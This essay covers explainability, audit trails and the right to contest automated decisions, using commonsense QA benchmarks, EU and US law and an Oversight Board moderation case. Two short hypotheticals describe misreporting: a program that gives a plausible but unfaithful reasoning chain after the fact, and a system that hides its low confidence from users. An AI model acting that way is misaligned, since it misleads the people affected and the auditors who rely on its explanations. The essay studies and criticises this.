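# Audit Trails and Contestability in Commonsense Reasoning Systems

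## What a commonsense system decides and what an evidence chain records

Commonsense reasoning systems are computer programs that reach conclusions by adding everyday assumptions to the text they receive. A person who reads "I left my umbrella on the train" assumes that the writer has got off the train and no longer has the umbrella, although the sentence states neither fact. A program that handles messages, claims or applications has to make the same kind of assumptions, and sometimes they decide something that matters to someone, such as whether an employer excuses an absence. If the decision is wrong, the error may be in an assumption the program added to the text.

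Audit trails and contestability are two ways to deal with such mistakes. An audit trail is a record that an organisation keeps so that others can check a decision later. It includes the inputs, the system version, the output, the evidence for the output and what people did with it. Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed if the challenge succeeds. Both depend on some account of how the system got from the text to the decision, and for a commonsense system that account has to include the assumptions the system added.

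### Questions that rest on unstated knowledge

A commonsense question is one whose answer depends on everyday knowledge that the text does not state. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents 12,247 of them as a multiple-choice test. One item reads "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?" and has five options: outside, park, roof, tree and air. The answer marked correct is "air". Choosing it requires knowing what a frisbee is for and recognizing that the answer should be more specific than "outside", which is just as true of most frisbees in play.

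CommonsenseQA is a set of questions meant to be hard to answer by word association alone. The questions are based on ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between concepts, such as "kettle, used for, boiling water". Each group of questions starts with one concept, such as "river", and three others that have the same relation to it: a waterfall, a bridge and a valley are all places one might find at a river. Crowd workers then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer, and each question was given two more wrong answers. Other workers checked the results. People answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, while the best language model of the time, a version of BERT trained on questions from the dataset, answered 55.9% correctly.

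That gap has closed. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested 25 model configurations on a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, with reasoning switched off, each got 86.5% right. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B got 84.5% when it answered at once and 90.5% when it first wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer. SII-Decision-27B had the top score, 91.0%. Duan and colleagues made it by training the same Qwen model to give immediately the answer it would have reached after reasoning. One percentage point is only two questions in this sample, so the order of the leading models means little, and the human figure comes from a different sample. SII-Decision-27B is about as accurate as the Qwen model that reasons in writing, but it outputs only its choice and a probability for each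 option, which leaves no reasoning to inspect.

### Defaults and exceptions

Much of the knowledge needed for such questions consists of defaults, which are assumptions that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". *CIKQA* (2022), a paper on teaching models to use this kind of knowledge, describes commonsense as "a kind of preference rather than fixed knowledge".

Default reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that new information can defeat a conclusion even when the original premises are still true. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. From "Tweety is a bird" and the default "birds normally fly", we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion no longer holds, though both original premises remain true. The inference relied on an unstated condition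 that no available information marked Tweety as an exception. This condition concerns the information the reasoner has, so anyone who knows more can defeat the conclusion.

Language researchers use "entailment" to mean that a person would typically infer the conclusion from the premises. An entailed conclusion can therefore still be false in a particular case.

Language models can miss exceptions to commonsense rules. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in which the usual assumption gives the wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. People normally walk such short distances, but the car has to get there too. In March 2026, eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40% on the five questions of this type, and the best model scored 80.3% on the whole set. Five questions is a small sample, and stronger models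 have come out since. Even if the scores are out of date, Tang's diagnosis may still hold: the models had the relevant knowledge but gave the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations.

### An invented case: the flight that landed at 6

The following case is invented. An employer uses a program to screen absences. An employee who did not come in on Monday writes: "my flight home landed at 6 on Monday". The program concludes that she could have started work at 9 and marks the absence unexcused. Written out, the reasoning needs at least these statements:

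| Statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Her flight home landed at 6 on Monday. | The employee's message |
| "6" means 6 in the morning. | The program's default |
| She lives near enough to work to get there by 9. | The program's default |
| She was fit to work after the flight. | The program's default |
| So she could have started work at 9. | Inference from the statements above |
| She did not start work at 9. | Attendance record |
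| An employee who could have started at 9 and did not is absent without excuse. | The employer's rule |
| So the absence is unexcused. | Inference from the rule and the facts |

The left-hand column is an evidence chain, which consists of the premises and steps that someone says lead from a question to an answer. The right-hand column gives the provenance of each premise, the record of where it came from. Only one line comes from the employee.

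The list could also include that Monday was a working day, or that the airport was the one near her home. There is no official list of hidden premises, and people disagree about which ones belong in an explanation. In *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis, annotators marked which facts were necessary to explain the answers to school science questions. Their agreement was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

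The employee might dispute a fact by showing a boarding pass that proves her plane landed at 6 in the evening. The line about the morning is then false, and the conclusion loses its support. A clerk can check the boarding pass in a minute.

Or she might point to an exception. The plane did land at 6 in the morning and she lives twenty minutes from the office, but she was sick for the whole flight. It may well be true that people who land at 6 are normally fit to work by 9, and her illness doesn't make that false, but the generalisation doesn't apply to her. The program is missing only the fact that she was ill that Monday. Deleting the default would be the wrong remedy, since it presumably works well enough for other people.

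She might also accept every fact in the table but object to the rule, arguing that nobody should have to start work three hours after an overnight flight. The employer can't settle this by looking up facts, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide whether to change or waive it. A program that corrects the facts and reruns the same chain will return "unexcused" every time.

### Chains, logs and trails

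A bare system log for this decision might hold the time of the request, an identifier for the message and the output "unexcused". The evidence chain contains the reasons for that output, but it may appear only briefly on a screen. An audit trail stores the chain and its provenance with the original message, the program version, the output, the manager's confirmation, and the employee's objection and its outcome. If the employer replaces the program in June, a reviewer in September needs the audit trail to find out what the old version did in March.

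*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. It takes several related terms from the guidelines of an expert group that the European Commission set up. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes that led to an output. Explainability means giving an account of the technical and human processes behind it. Redress means an accessible way to remedy an unfair result. The paper uses contestability a little more broadly than the definition above, so that human operators and third parties, as well as the person concerned, can contest a decision.

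When technical reasons prevent anyone from explaining a system's output, the guidelines call for other measures, such as traceability and auditability. These give the employee with the evening flight a weak substitute for an explanation, because an auditor could find the message, the version number and the output all in order and still miss the assumption about the morning.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

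An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the absence program has learned from old records that Monday absences usually end as unexcused, marks this one accordingly, and then generates the chain about the flight. The chain is plausible, but when the employee proves that she landed in the evening, the result stays the same because the program never used the landing time to reach it.

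People can write plausible explanations without any program behind them. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, had annotators write out the unstated facts for 10,962 questions from the test, both for the right answer and against the wrong ones. For the frisbee question, they wrote that a frisbee is a disc made for skimming through the air, that it can be outside or in a park whether or not anyone is playing, and that it may end up on a roof or in a tree after play. Human judges gave full marks to the supporting facts in 83% of sampled items and to the facts against the wrong answers in 67%. These ratings measure how well the text convinces a reader. They could not measure faithfulness, because the annotators were explaining the answer key and there was no model's choice for the text to be faithful to.

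The Cambridge thesis instead requires an explanation to accurately represent the facts the model used. It reports that two existing commonsense models, which select their explanations from a knowledge graph, fell far short of this standard. So even an explanation made entirely of correct links from a knowledge graph may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Contesting a decision and getting advice for next time

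Recourse is advice on what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time, and it assumes the present decision is correct. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, mentions the guides that the credit-rating companies FICO and Experian suggest for improving a credit score. He adds that some ways to raise the score, such as asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, don't make anyone more able to repay a debt. For the absent employee, recourse might be advice to book a flight that lands on Sunday. That may be sensible, but it doesn't help someone whose plane landed on Monday evening and who already has an unexcused absence on her file.

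A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. It can help a person plan future actions or challenge the decision. For example, a program might tell an employee that it would have excused her absence if her flight had landed at noon. If she landed at 6 a.m., she can use this only to plan her next trip. But if she landed at 6 p.m., she learns that the program had the wrong time, which she could use to start a challenge.

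### Why show the evidence

Lipton commented on new European Union rules that seemed to promise people both an explanation of algorithmic decisions and a way to contest them. He suggests that to help people contest a decision, an explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, meaning statements that evidence could show to be false. It must also offer some natural way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they turn out to be false. "6 means 6 in the morning" is falsifiable, but "Your attendance profile indicates low reliability" gives the employee nothing to disprove. Even an evidence chain in which she can check every line fails Lipton's test if nobody reads her reply.

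These conditions take up a few lines in a paper about other things, and they fit some challenges better than others. The employee who objects to the rule does not dispute any proposition in the chain. She can use the chain to find the rule, but then she needs an argument that it is unfair and someone with the power to accept that argument.

Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, argue from duty. They apply Immanuel Kant's principle that an action taken for certain reasons is wrong if everyone taking it for those reasons would contradict them. They imagine a question-answering system that has low confidence in an answer and cannot explain how it reached it, but returns it anyway on the assumption that the user does not know better and will trust it. If all such systems did this, users would lose trust in them and stop using them, and the assumption would no longer be true.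 Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that reasoning should come before the answer and inform it. They therefore object to methods that generate an explanation after the answer, and prefer systems that reach the answer through the reasoning, for instance by following links through a knowledge graph.

The argument depends on a prediction that users would lose trust, and if they went on trusting unexplained answers there would be no contradiction. It is also aimed at systems that hide their doubts, so it might not apply to one that seldom had reason for doubt. Prabhumoye and colleagues anticipate at least the second problem. They hold that explanations matter even for a near-perfect system, because a source may be wrong even when the system interprets it correctly, a user may need to ask what an ambiguous answer means, and people come to trust a system partly through its explanations. The point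 about sources seems the most useful in a dispute. A program can process "landed at 6" without error even though the message omits whether the time was a.m. or p.m.

Many engineers would say that a system that is nearly always right doesn't need an evidence chain. Chains take effort to produce and read, and clerks, who also make mistakes, rarely write down their premises. Lipton concedes that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. SII-Decision-27B, at 91% with no reasoning text, seems to be an example.

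However, there is evidence that test scores are a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared the scores of 23 open-weight models on four commonsense tests (CommonsenseQA was not among them) with their results on eight tasks that call for similar unstated knowledge. The test scores helped to predict how well a model would track people's false beliefs or judge whether a story was physically possible, but they were poor predictors of how well it would recognize sarcasm. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), a reworked version of CommonsenseQA, has questions about the plausibility of pairs of answers. Models not trained on the task did well when both answers had to be plausible and far worse when neither could be. "Unexcused" is a conclusion of the second kind, because it means the employee was neither ill nor delayed nor on leave.

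Still, better models may well close these gaps. A more lasting reply is that the affected person may know facts that the system lacks. A typical CommonsenseQA question is where a frisbee is likely to be, and the likely answer is correct by design. The absence decision concerns what happened to one employee on a particular Monday, and the likely answer is wrong for anyone whose Monday was unusual. A program with a perfect score on CommonsenseQA would still mark down the employee who was sick on the plane, because her message does not mention the illness, a fact she can supply in a sentence.

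This reply shows only that the employee should get a hearing. An employer could give her one without revealing the chain, by asking everyone with an unexcused absence for more details. But she would then have to guess which details matter. If she landed in the evening, she might never think to say so, because it is obvious to her. The chain is worth showing because she can use it to find the line that only she can correct. The reply doesn't apply when a program answers quiz questions and the result affects nobody, and accuracy may be enough in that case.

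### Five questions to put to any method

How much a system's evidence would help somebody in the employee's position depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the chain determine the answer? If the program would have returned "unexcused" with a different chain or with none, disproving a premise achieves nothing.
2. Can a layperson read it? A chain in formal logic can be exact and complete, and the employee may still need an expert to tell her that it contains an assumption about the morning.
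3. Can the person enter a correction? Some systems display their premises and accept no reply.
4. Does the correction change the answer? A program might store "landed at 6 in the evening" as a comment and return the same result. It should also leave the result alone when the correction is beside the point, as when she fixes the spelling of the airline's name.
5. Must anyone act on it? The program's new output may say "excused" while her personnel file stays as it was, unless a contract, a law or a company procedure obliges somebody to change the file. No design of the program can guarantee this, and an objection to the rule itself depends on it entirely.

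## A refused phone contract: what EU law lets a person ask for

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too low. The customer, called CK in court documents, wanted to know how the credit-rating company behind the assessment, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had arrived at her rating. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. Its ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what an explanation of an automated decision has to contain.

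The company's system scored credit from recorded details such as a person's date of birth, address and sex. It did not reason over text or infer what the text left unsaid. But the provisions in the case cover automated decisions about people in general, so the employee with the Monday flight could also rely on them if her case met the same conditions.

### A good score and a refusal

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, as required by Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative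 Court found that CK could not tell from the information she had received how the company had predicted her behaviour. The court's decision became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused because it considered that the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision.

CK challenged that refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to hand over the data it had processed about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

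There was reason to want a check, because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court was right about this mismatch, the account of equal weighting was not a faithful description of what had produced the refusal, and CK could have refuted every line of it without changing the outcome.

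### What the company had to explain

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose counterparts in other EU languages have different senses. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian text uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and took the phrase to cover all relevant information about how a system uses personal data to produce a result.

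The main rule is that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her tell which of her data went into the decision. An organisation has this duty even if its system is complicated.

Disclosing an algorithm or describing every step in detail does not meet this standard, because a layperson could not follow either. This makes the Vienna expert's list less useful. CK could have the formula and her value for every factor and still need another expert to explain why the operator turned her down. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula, but disclosing only that is not enough.

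The Court suggested one acceptable method, a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information transparent enough. A counterfactual explanation is short, but it reveals only the factors that somebody chose to vary, and it has further limits when a person wants a decision overturned.

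To address the mismatch between the two scores, CK can use her ordinary right of access to her data to obtain the profile the company actually used. If it differs from the one she received, the company has to explain how it obtained the real one. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, and a convincing story composed afterwards would not satisfy it.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. Under the CJEU's ruling, she can check her own data, but the expert's comparison list also contained other people's scores. If a company objects to disclosing such data, a court or authority decides how much she sees, so she may have to rely on someone else to check that the explanation is true.

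### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued in its defence that its method was secret. Austrian law supported this argument because the national data protection act generally ruled out access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of that kind. It accepted that the right to personal data protection is not absolute and that trade secrets count against disclosure. But the company cannot weigh these interests alone. It must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. According to a recital of the GDPR (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the person should not end up receiving nothing.

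Under this procedure, the company discloses the secret to someone who can test its claim. The process is slow, as CK's case shows, and a judge who receives a scoring formula will probably need an expert to explain it.

Vendors of commonsense systems may have a weaker claim to secrecy than credit scorers. Under the EU directive on trade secrets, information qualifies only if it is not generally known in the relevant circles, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The instructions and training data behind the absence program could meet that test. The assumption that "6" means 6 in the morning hardly could, because most people know such everyday defaults. The directive also protects an unusual combination of known parts, so a vendor could still object to publishing its whole stock of defaults, but the employee needs only the few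 that the program applied to her.

### The right to contest, and its limits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

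The CJEU held that the main purpose of the information owed under Article 15(1)(h) is to let the person use her rights under Article 22(3), which would not fully protect her if she had to argue without knowing the reasons. The Court called the right to an explanation a "genuine right". Lawyers had long disputed whether it existed, because the GDPR's articles never use the phrase "right to an explanation" and only a recital mentions obtaining one.

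Article 22(3) guarantees a hearing from a human but sets no standard for when that human must change the result. The ruling in CK's case dealt only with information, and it would not oblige the phone operator to offer her a contract if the company corrected her profile.

The correction from the employee who was sick on the plane is information about her health, which the GDPR treats as a special category of data. Article 22(4) bars solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. Without one of those exceptions, the employer could not let the program decide again using her reply. A manager would have to consider it, which is probably what she wants.

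All these rights depend on the decision being "solely" automated, so a business could try to avoid them by having one company produce a score and another make the decision. The CJEU addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers credit refusals. The dispute was whether a score is itself a decision when a bank makes the final choice. The Court held that it is, if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT reports that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that the opposite ruling would have left a gap in protection, because the duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the bank, which did not know how the agency had produced it.

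Because of SCHUFA, CK could direct her questions at the company that rated her. The judgment helps the employee less directly, since her employer runs the program and a manager confirms each result. EU data protection authorities consider that Article 22 still applies when a person routinely signs off automated results without any real influence on them. But if the manager reads the messages and sometimes overrules the program, the decision is not solely automated, and the employee loses the rights that apply to such decisions. She also has to show that one unexcused absence affects her significantly. A dismissal would surely qualify, but a note on her file might not.

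### What the ruling would require of a language system

If the employee met those conditions, her employer would have to tell her that the program used her message and attendance record, and explain in plain words how it got from these to "unexcused". The inference that she landed in the morning is arguably itself personal data, since the program generated it about her, so she could also ask for it under the ordinary right of access.

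The employer might satisfy the ruling by telling her how a different landing time would have changed the result. It would not have to give her the program's code or a printout of every operation, and the ruling does not require a list of premises.

The ruling is hardest to apply when the program is a large language model. The employer can truthfully say that it gave the model her message with certain instructions and that the model returned an answer, but this gives her nothing to contest. If the employer instead asks the model to explain itself, the explanation may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and the Court asked for what the organisation "actually applied". The Court never had to decide what happens when the organisation does not know. Since complexity is no excuse, a strict court might conclude that an employer should not make decisions of this kind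 with a program it can't explain, while a lenient one might accept the employer's basic description together with a tested counterfactual.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, adds duties for those it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on the list, and a program that evaluates employees' conduct may well be too. A provider can exempt a system in these areas if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must record the exemption in a public database, but EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights groups, complains that after this year's amendment the entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons.

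Article 12 comes closest to requiring an audit trail. High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes for the logs: finding situations in which the system becomes risky or changes substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. Explaining a result to the person affected is not among them. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of use and the input that led to a match. Even that list does not include reasons, so the bare log described earlier might comply.

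Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that makes the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months. Article 12 gives the affected person no right to see these logs. Authorities can ask for them, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which regulates these systems.

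According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the person may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted) and have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", the right also covers decisions that a manager takes with the program's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves mainly decisions for which the GDPR provides no such right.

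In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III and leaves the Act's general starting date where it was. For systems in Annex III the result is as follows:

| Duty or right | Place in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
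| Ability to record events (Article 12) | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation for the affected person (Article 86) | Chapter IX, Section 4 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 already applies, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lawyer for the employee could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III by name, that anyone can read the list today, and that the legislators chose to postpone three sections but not the remedies.

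Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies the whole regulation to "operators", including deployers, only if their system reaches the market after the high-risk rules start or its design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, an employer whose program is already in use owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and will owe none after 2027 unless the program's design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment's recitals discuss this grace period in terms of providers' certification and product design, which somewhat supports a narrower reading. EDRi warns that the delay rewards companies for getting systems onto the market before the deadline. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, though the European Commission has proposed amending that law too.

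### Does the law require an evidence chain?

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, comes close to saying that it does. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that Article 86 should be interpreted in line with CK's case. An explanation would then cover the specific data and other inputs, how the deployer used them, and how they led to a specific outcome. BEUC reasons from the purpose of an explanation, which is to let people use their right to complain. They need grounds for a complaint, so BEUC concludes that the explanation must include whatever would reveal a violation. This argument is strong for a commonsense system, because an explanation that left out the assumption about the morning would withhold the one thing the employee could contest.

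The opposing case relies on what the Court and the legislators wrote. The CJEU rejected a detailed account of all the steps as an explanation but was open to a counterfactual, which contains no chain of steps. Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, and Article 12 requires a record of events. BEUC says that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR, but the two texts share little more than the word "meaningful". BEUC also devotes much of its paper to requesting guidelines on these duties, which would be less urgent if the law were clear. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

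The opposing case is the better reading of the present law, because no provision here requires an organisation to produce or store a list of premises with their provenance. Still, the Court objected to describing every step because people could not understand the resulting description, and they can understand a chain of eight short sentences. When a decision depends on one hidden assumption, it is hard to see how an explanation could be faithful, short and useful for a challenge without stating that assumption. Keeping evidence chains would make the GDPR duty easier to meet, though an organisation could meet it in another way.

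### A narrower rule in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender may not merely say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

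The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so there is no dispute over whether it was "solely" automated. Lenders must also keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. This record is fuller than Article 12 requires, and the period is longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. But Regulation B does not entitle the applicant to have a human reconsider the refusal. If an error in her credit file caused it, she can dispute the entry under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the reporting agency must investigate. Regulation B covers only credit, so it would not help an employee in Ohio whose employer misread her landing time.

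## A removed social media post: appealing a judgment about language

Content moderators, who decide which posts may stay on a platform, often have to judge what somebody meant by a phrase, whereas credit scorers work from recorded details such as age and address. In August 2021, Facebook removed a post in which an Indigenous artist quoted the phrase "Kill the Indian" to condemn it. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals. The Board's 2021 *Wampum belt* decision traces how the mistake happened. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations only oblige the company to respond.

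### The artist's post

The post showed a wampum belt, a North American Indigenous art form that weaves shells into images to record stories and agreements. The text included the work's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", and listed what the images depicted, from "Theft of the Innocent" to "Bring Our Children Home". The belt was about Kamloops, British Columbia, where a First Nation had announced in May that it had found unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The artist apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors and said its "sole purpose" was to bring awareness to "this horrific story".

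Two of Meta's machine-learning classifiers flagged the post the day after it went up, though no user had reported it. The first analysed the content and predicted, with low confidence, that it broke the hate speech rules. The second used contextual signals to predict that many people might see it. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who removed it the same day. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region also found the post to be hate speech.

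The artist then appealed to the Board. When the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the removal again, called it an "enforcement error" and restored the post on 27 August. Meta did not tell the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board had asked to see its messages to the artist. It did not mention in that message that the appeal to the Board had led to the restoration.

### Mistaking a quotation for an attack

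A moderation classifier scores how likely a post is to break a rule, without having to answer a question about the world as a model taking CommonsenseQA does. But whoever acts on the score still has to make a judgment that the flagged words don't settle. Facebook's rules banned violent speech aimed at people because of their ethnicity, but allowed users to share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, so which provision applies depends on whose words they are and why the user repeats them. A moderator might reasonably assume by default that a person who posts a call to kill an ethnic group means it, but someone who quotes a historical slogan in the title of an artwork is an exception.

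The Association on American Indian Affairs told the Board that the slogan comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who established the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. It summed up a policy of forcing Native children to give up their culture. Canada ran similar schools, and its Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that at least 4,100 pupils died. A reviewer who knew this history would probably have recognised the title at once.

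Meta said its reviewers did not need to know it, because the artist had stated the purpose of the post. The Board thought the purpose would have been clear even without that statement, from the quotation marks around the title, the explanation of the belt and viewers' comments. On either view, the reviewers had enough evidence. The absence program, by contrast, had no way to detect that the employee was ill.

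The Board suspected that the internal guidance had contributed to the removal. Under that guidance, moderators were to lean towards removal when a user's intent was unclear, and even a clear statement of intent would not always change the meaning of a hateful post. The guidance also gave them little help in recognising counter speech, which cites hatred in order to oppose it. The Board thought it conceivable too that reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region had less experience with the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America, but nobody could confirm either explanation.

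### No record of the reviewers' reasons

Meta could not tell the Board why two people had made the same mistake, and it confirmed that its moderators do not record their reasoning for individual decisions. An evidence chain for the removal would have had to include a line such as "the artist is using the phrase to attack Indigenous people", which the artist could have refuted by pointing to the rest of the post.

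The lack of records also made it hard for Meta to measure its mistakes. Reviewers marked posts as violating or non-violating, but did not have to note when a post stayed up because it condemned hatred or raised awareness. Meta therefore could not automatically sample such posts to check how well its reviewers handled them. It did measure the overall accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but the Board objected that a system can do well on average and still do badly on a small group of posts where errors are especially harmful. Although Meta kept its classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days, it said it did not have enough time to prepare the performance figures the Board requested.

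The second reviewer did not know that the artist had contested the removal, or what the first reviewer had decided. Meta believed this information would bias the second review, and it might, since a reviewer who sees an earlier verdict could defer to it. But a reviewer who does not know that anyone disputes the decision has no particular reason to look for an exception.

The Board overturned the removal and made three recommendations. The Board said Meta should tell users promptly and accurately what it has done with their content, and acknowledge the Board's part in it. Meta should also test whether reviewers are more accurate when they know they are handling an appeal, ideally with context from the user. Finally, it should measure accuracy on artistic and human rights posts that the hate speech policy allows, and check whether accuracy varies with the reviewer's location. None of the three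 would require moderators to write down their reasons, perhaps because they handle so many posts a day.

### Three steps under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives users in Europe a more formal way to appeal. Its rights apply whether a person or a program made the decision, unlike the GDPR's right to contest.

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts someone's content or account must send them a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists what the statement must contain. The platform must describe the restriction and the facts it relied on, and disclose whether it used automated means. It must name the law or the clause of its own terms that it applied, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to seek redress. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public Transparency Database.

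Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to make them. The GDPR has no comparable rule on when a decision must change.

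Article 21 adds independent bodies that national regulators certify to settle disputes out of court. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one of them works. A user fills in a short form without paying a fee, and the Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. This took 65 days on average. The decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith.

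In October 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a preliminary European Commission finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain an appeal or support it with evidence. An artist with the same complaint could have pressed a button to disagree but could not have written that the title was a quotation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

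It is unclear whether anyone will properly read what users submit. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Stroebele Romero (2026) doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough to overturn unjustified account bans. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play.

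### How specific the stated reasons are

Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide how much detail to give.

Brandes examined 25 statements in the Transparency Database, each from a different platform. A language model graded them and he checked the grades. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Many simply repeated the rule or its category. One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The best statement came from a platform that had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use. The statement named both permissions, so the developer can check the claim and answer it.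 Another platform told a host that they could offer short stays again after updating their registration details, which doesn't help a host whose details were already correct.

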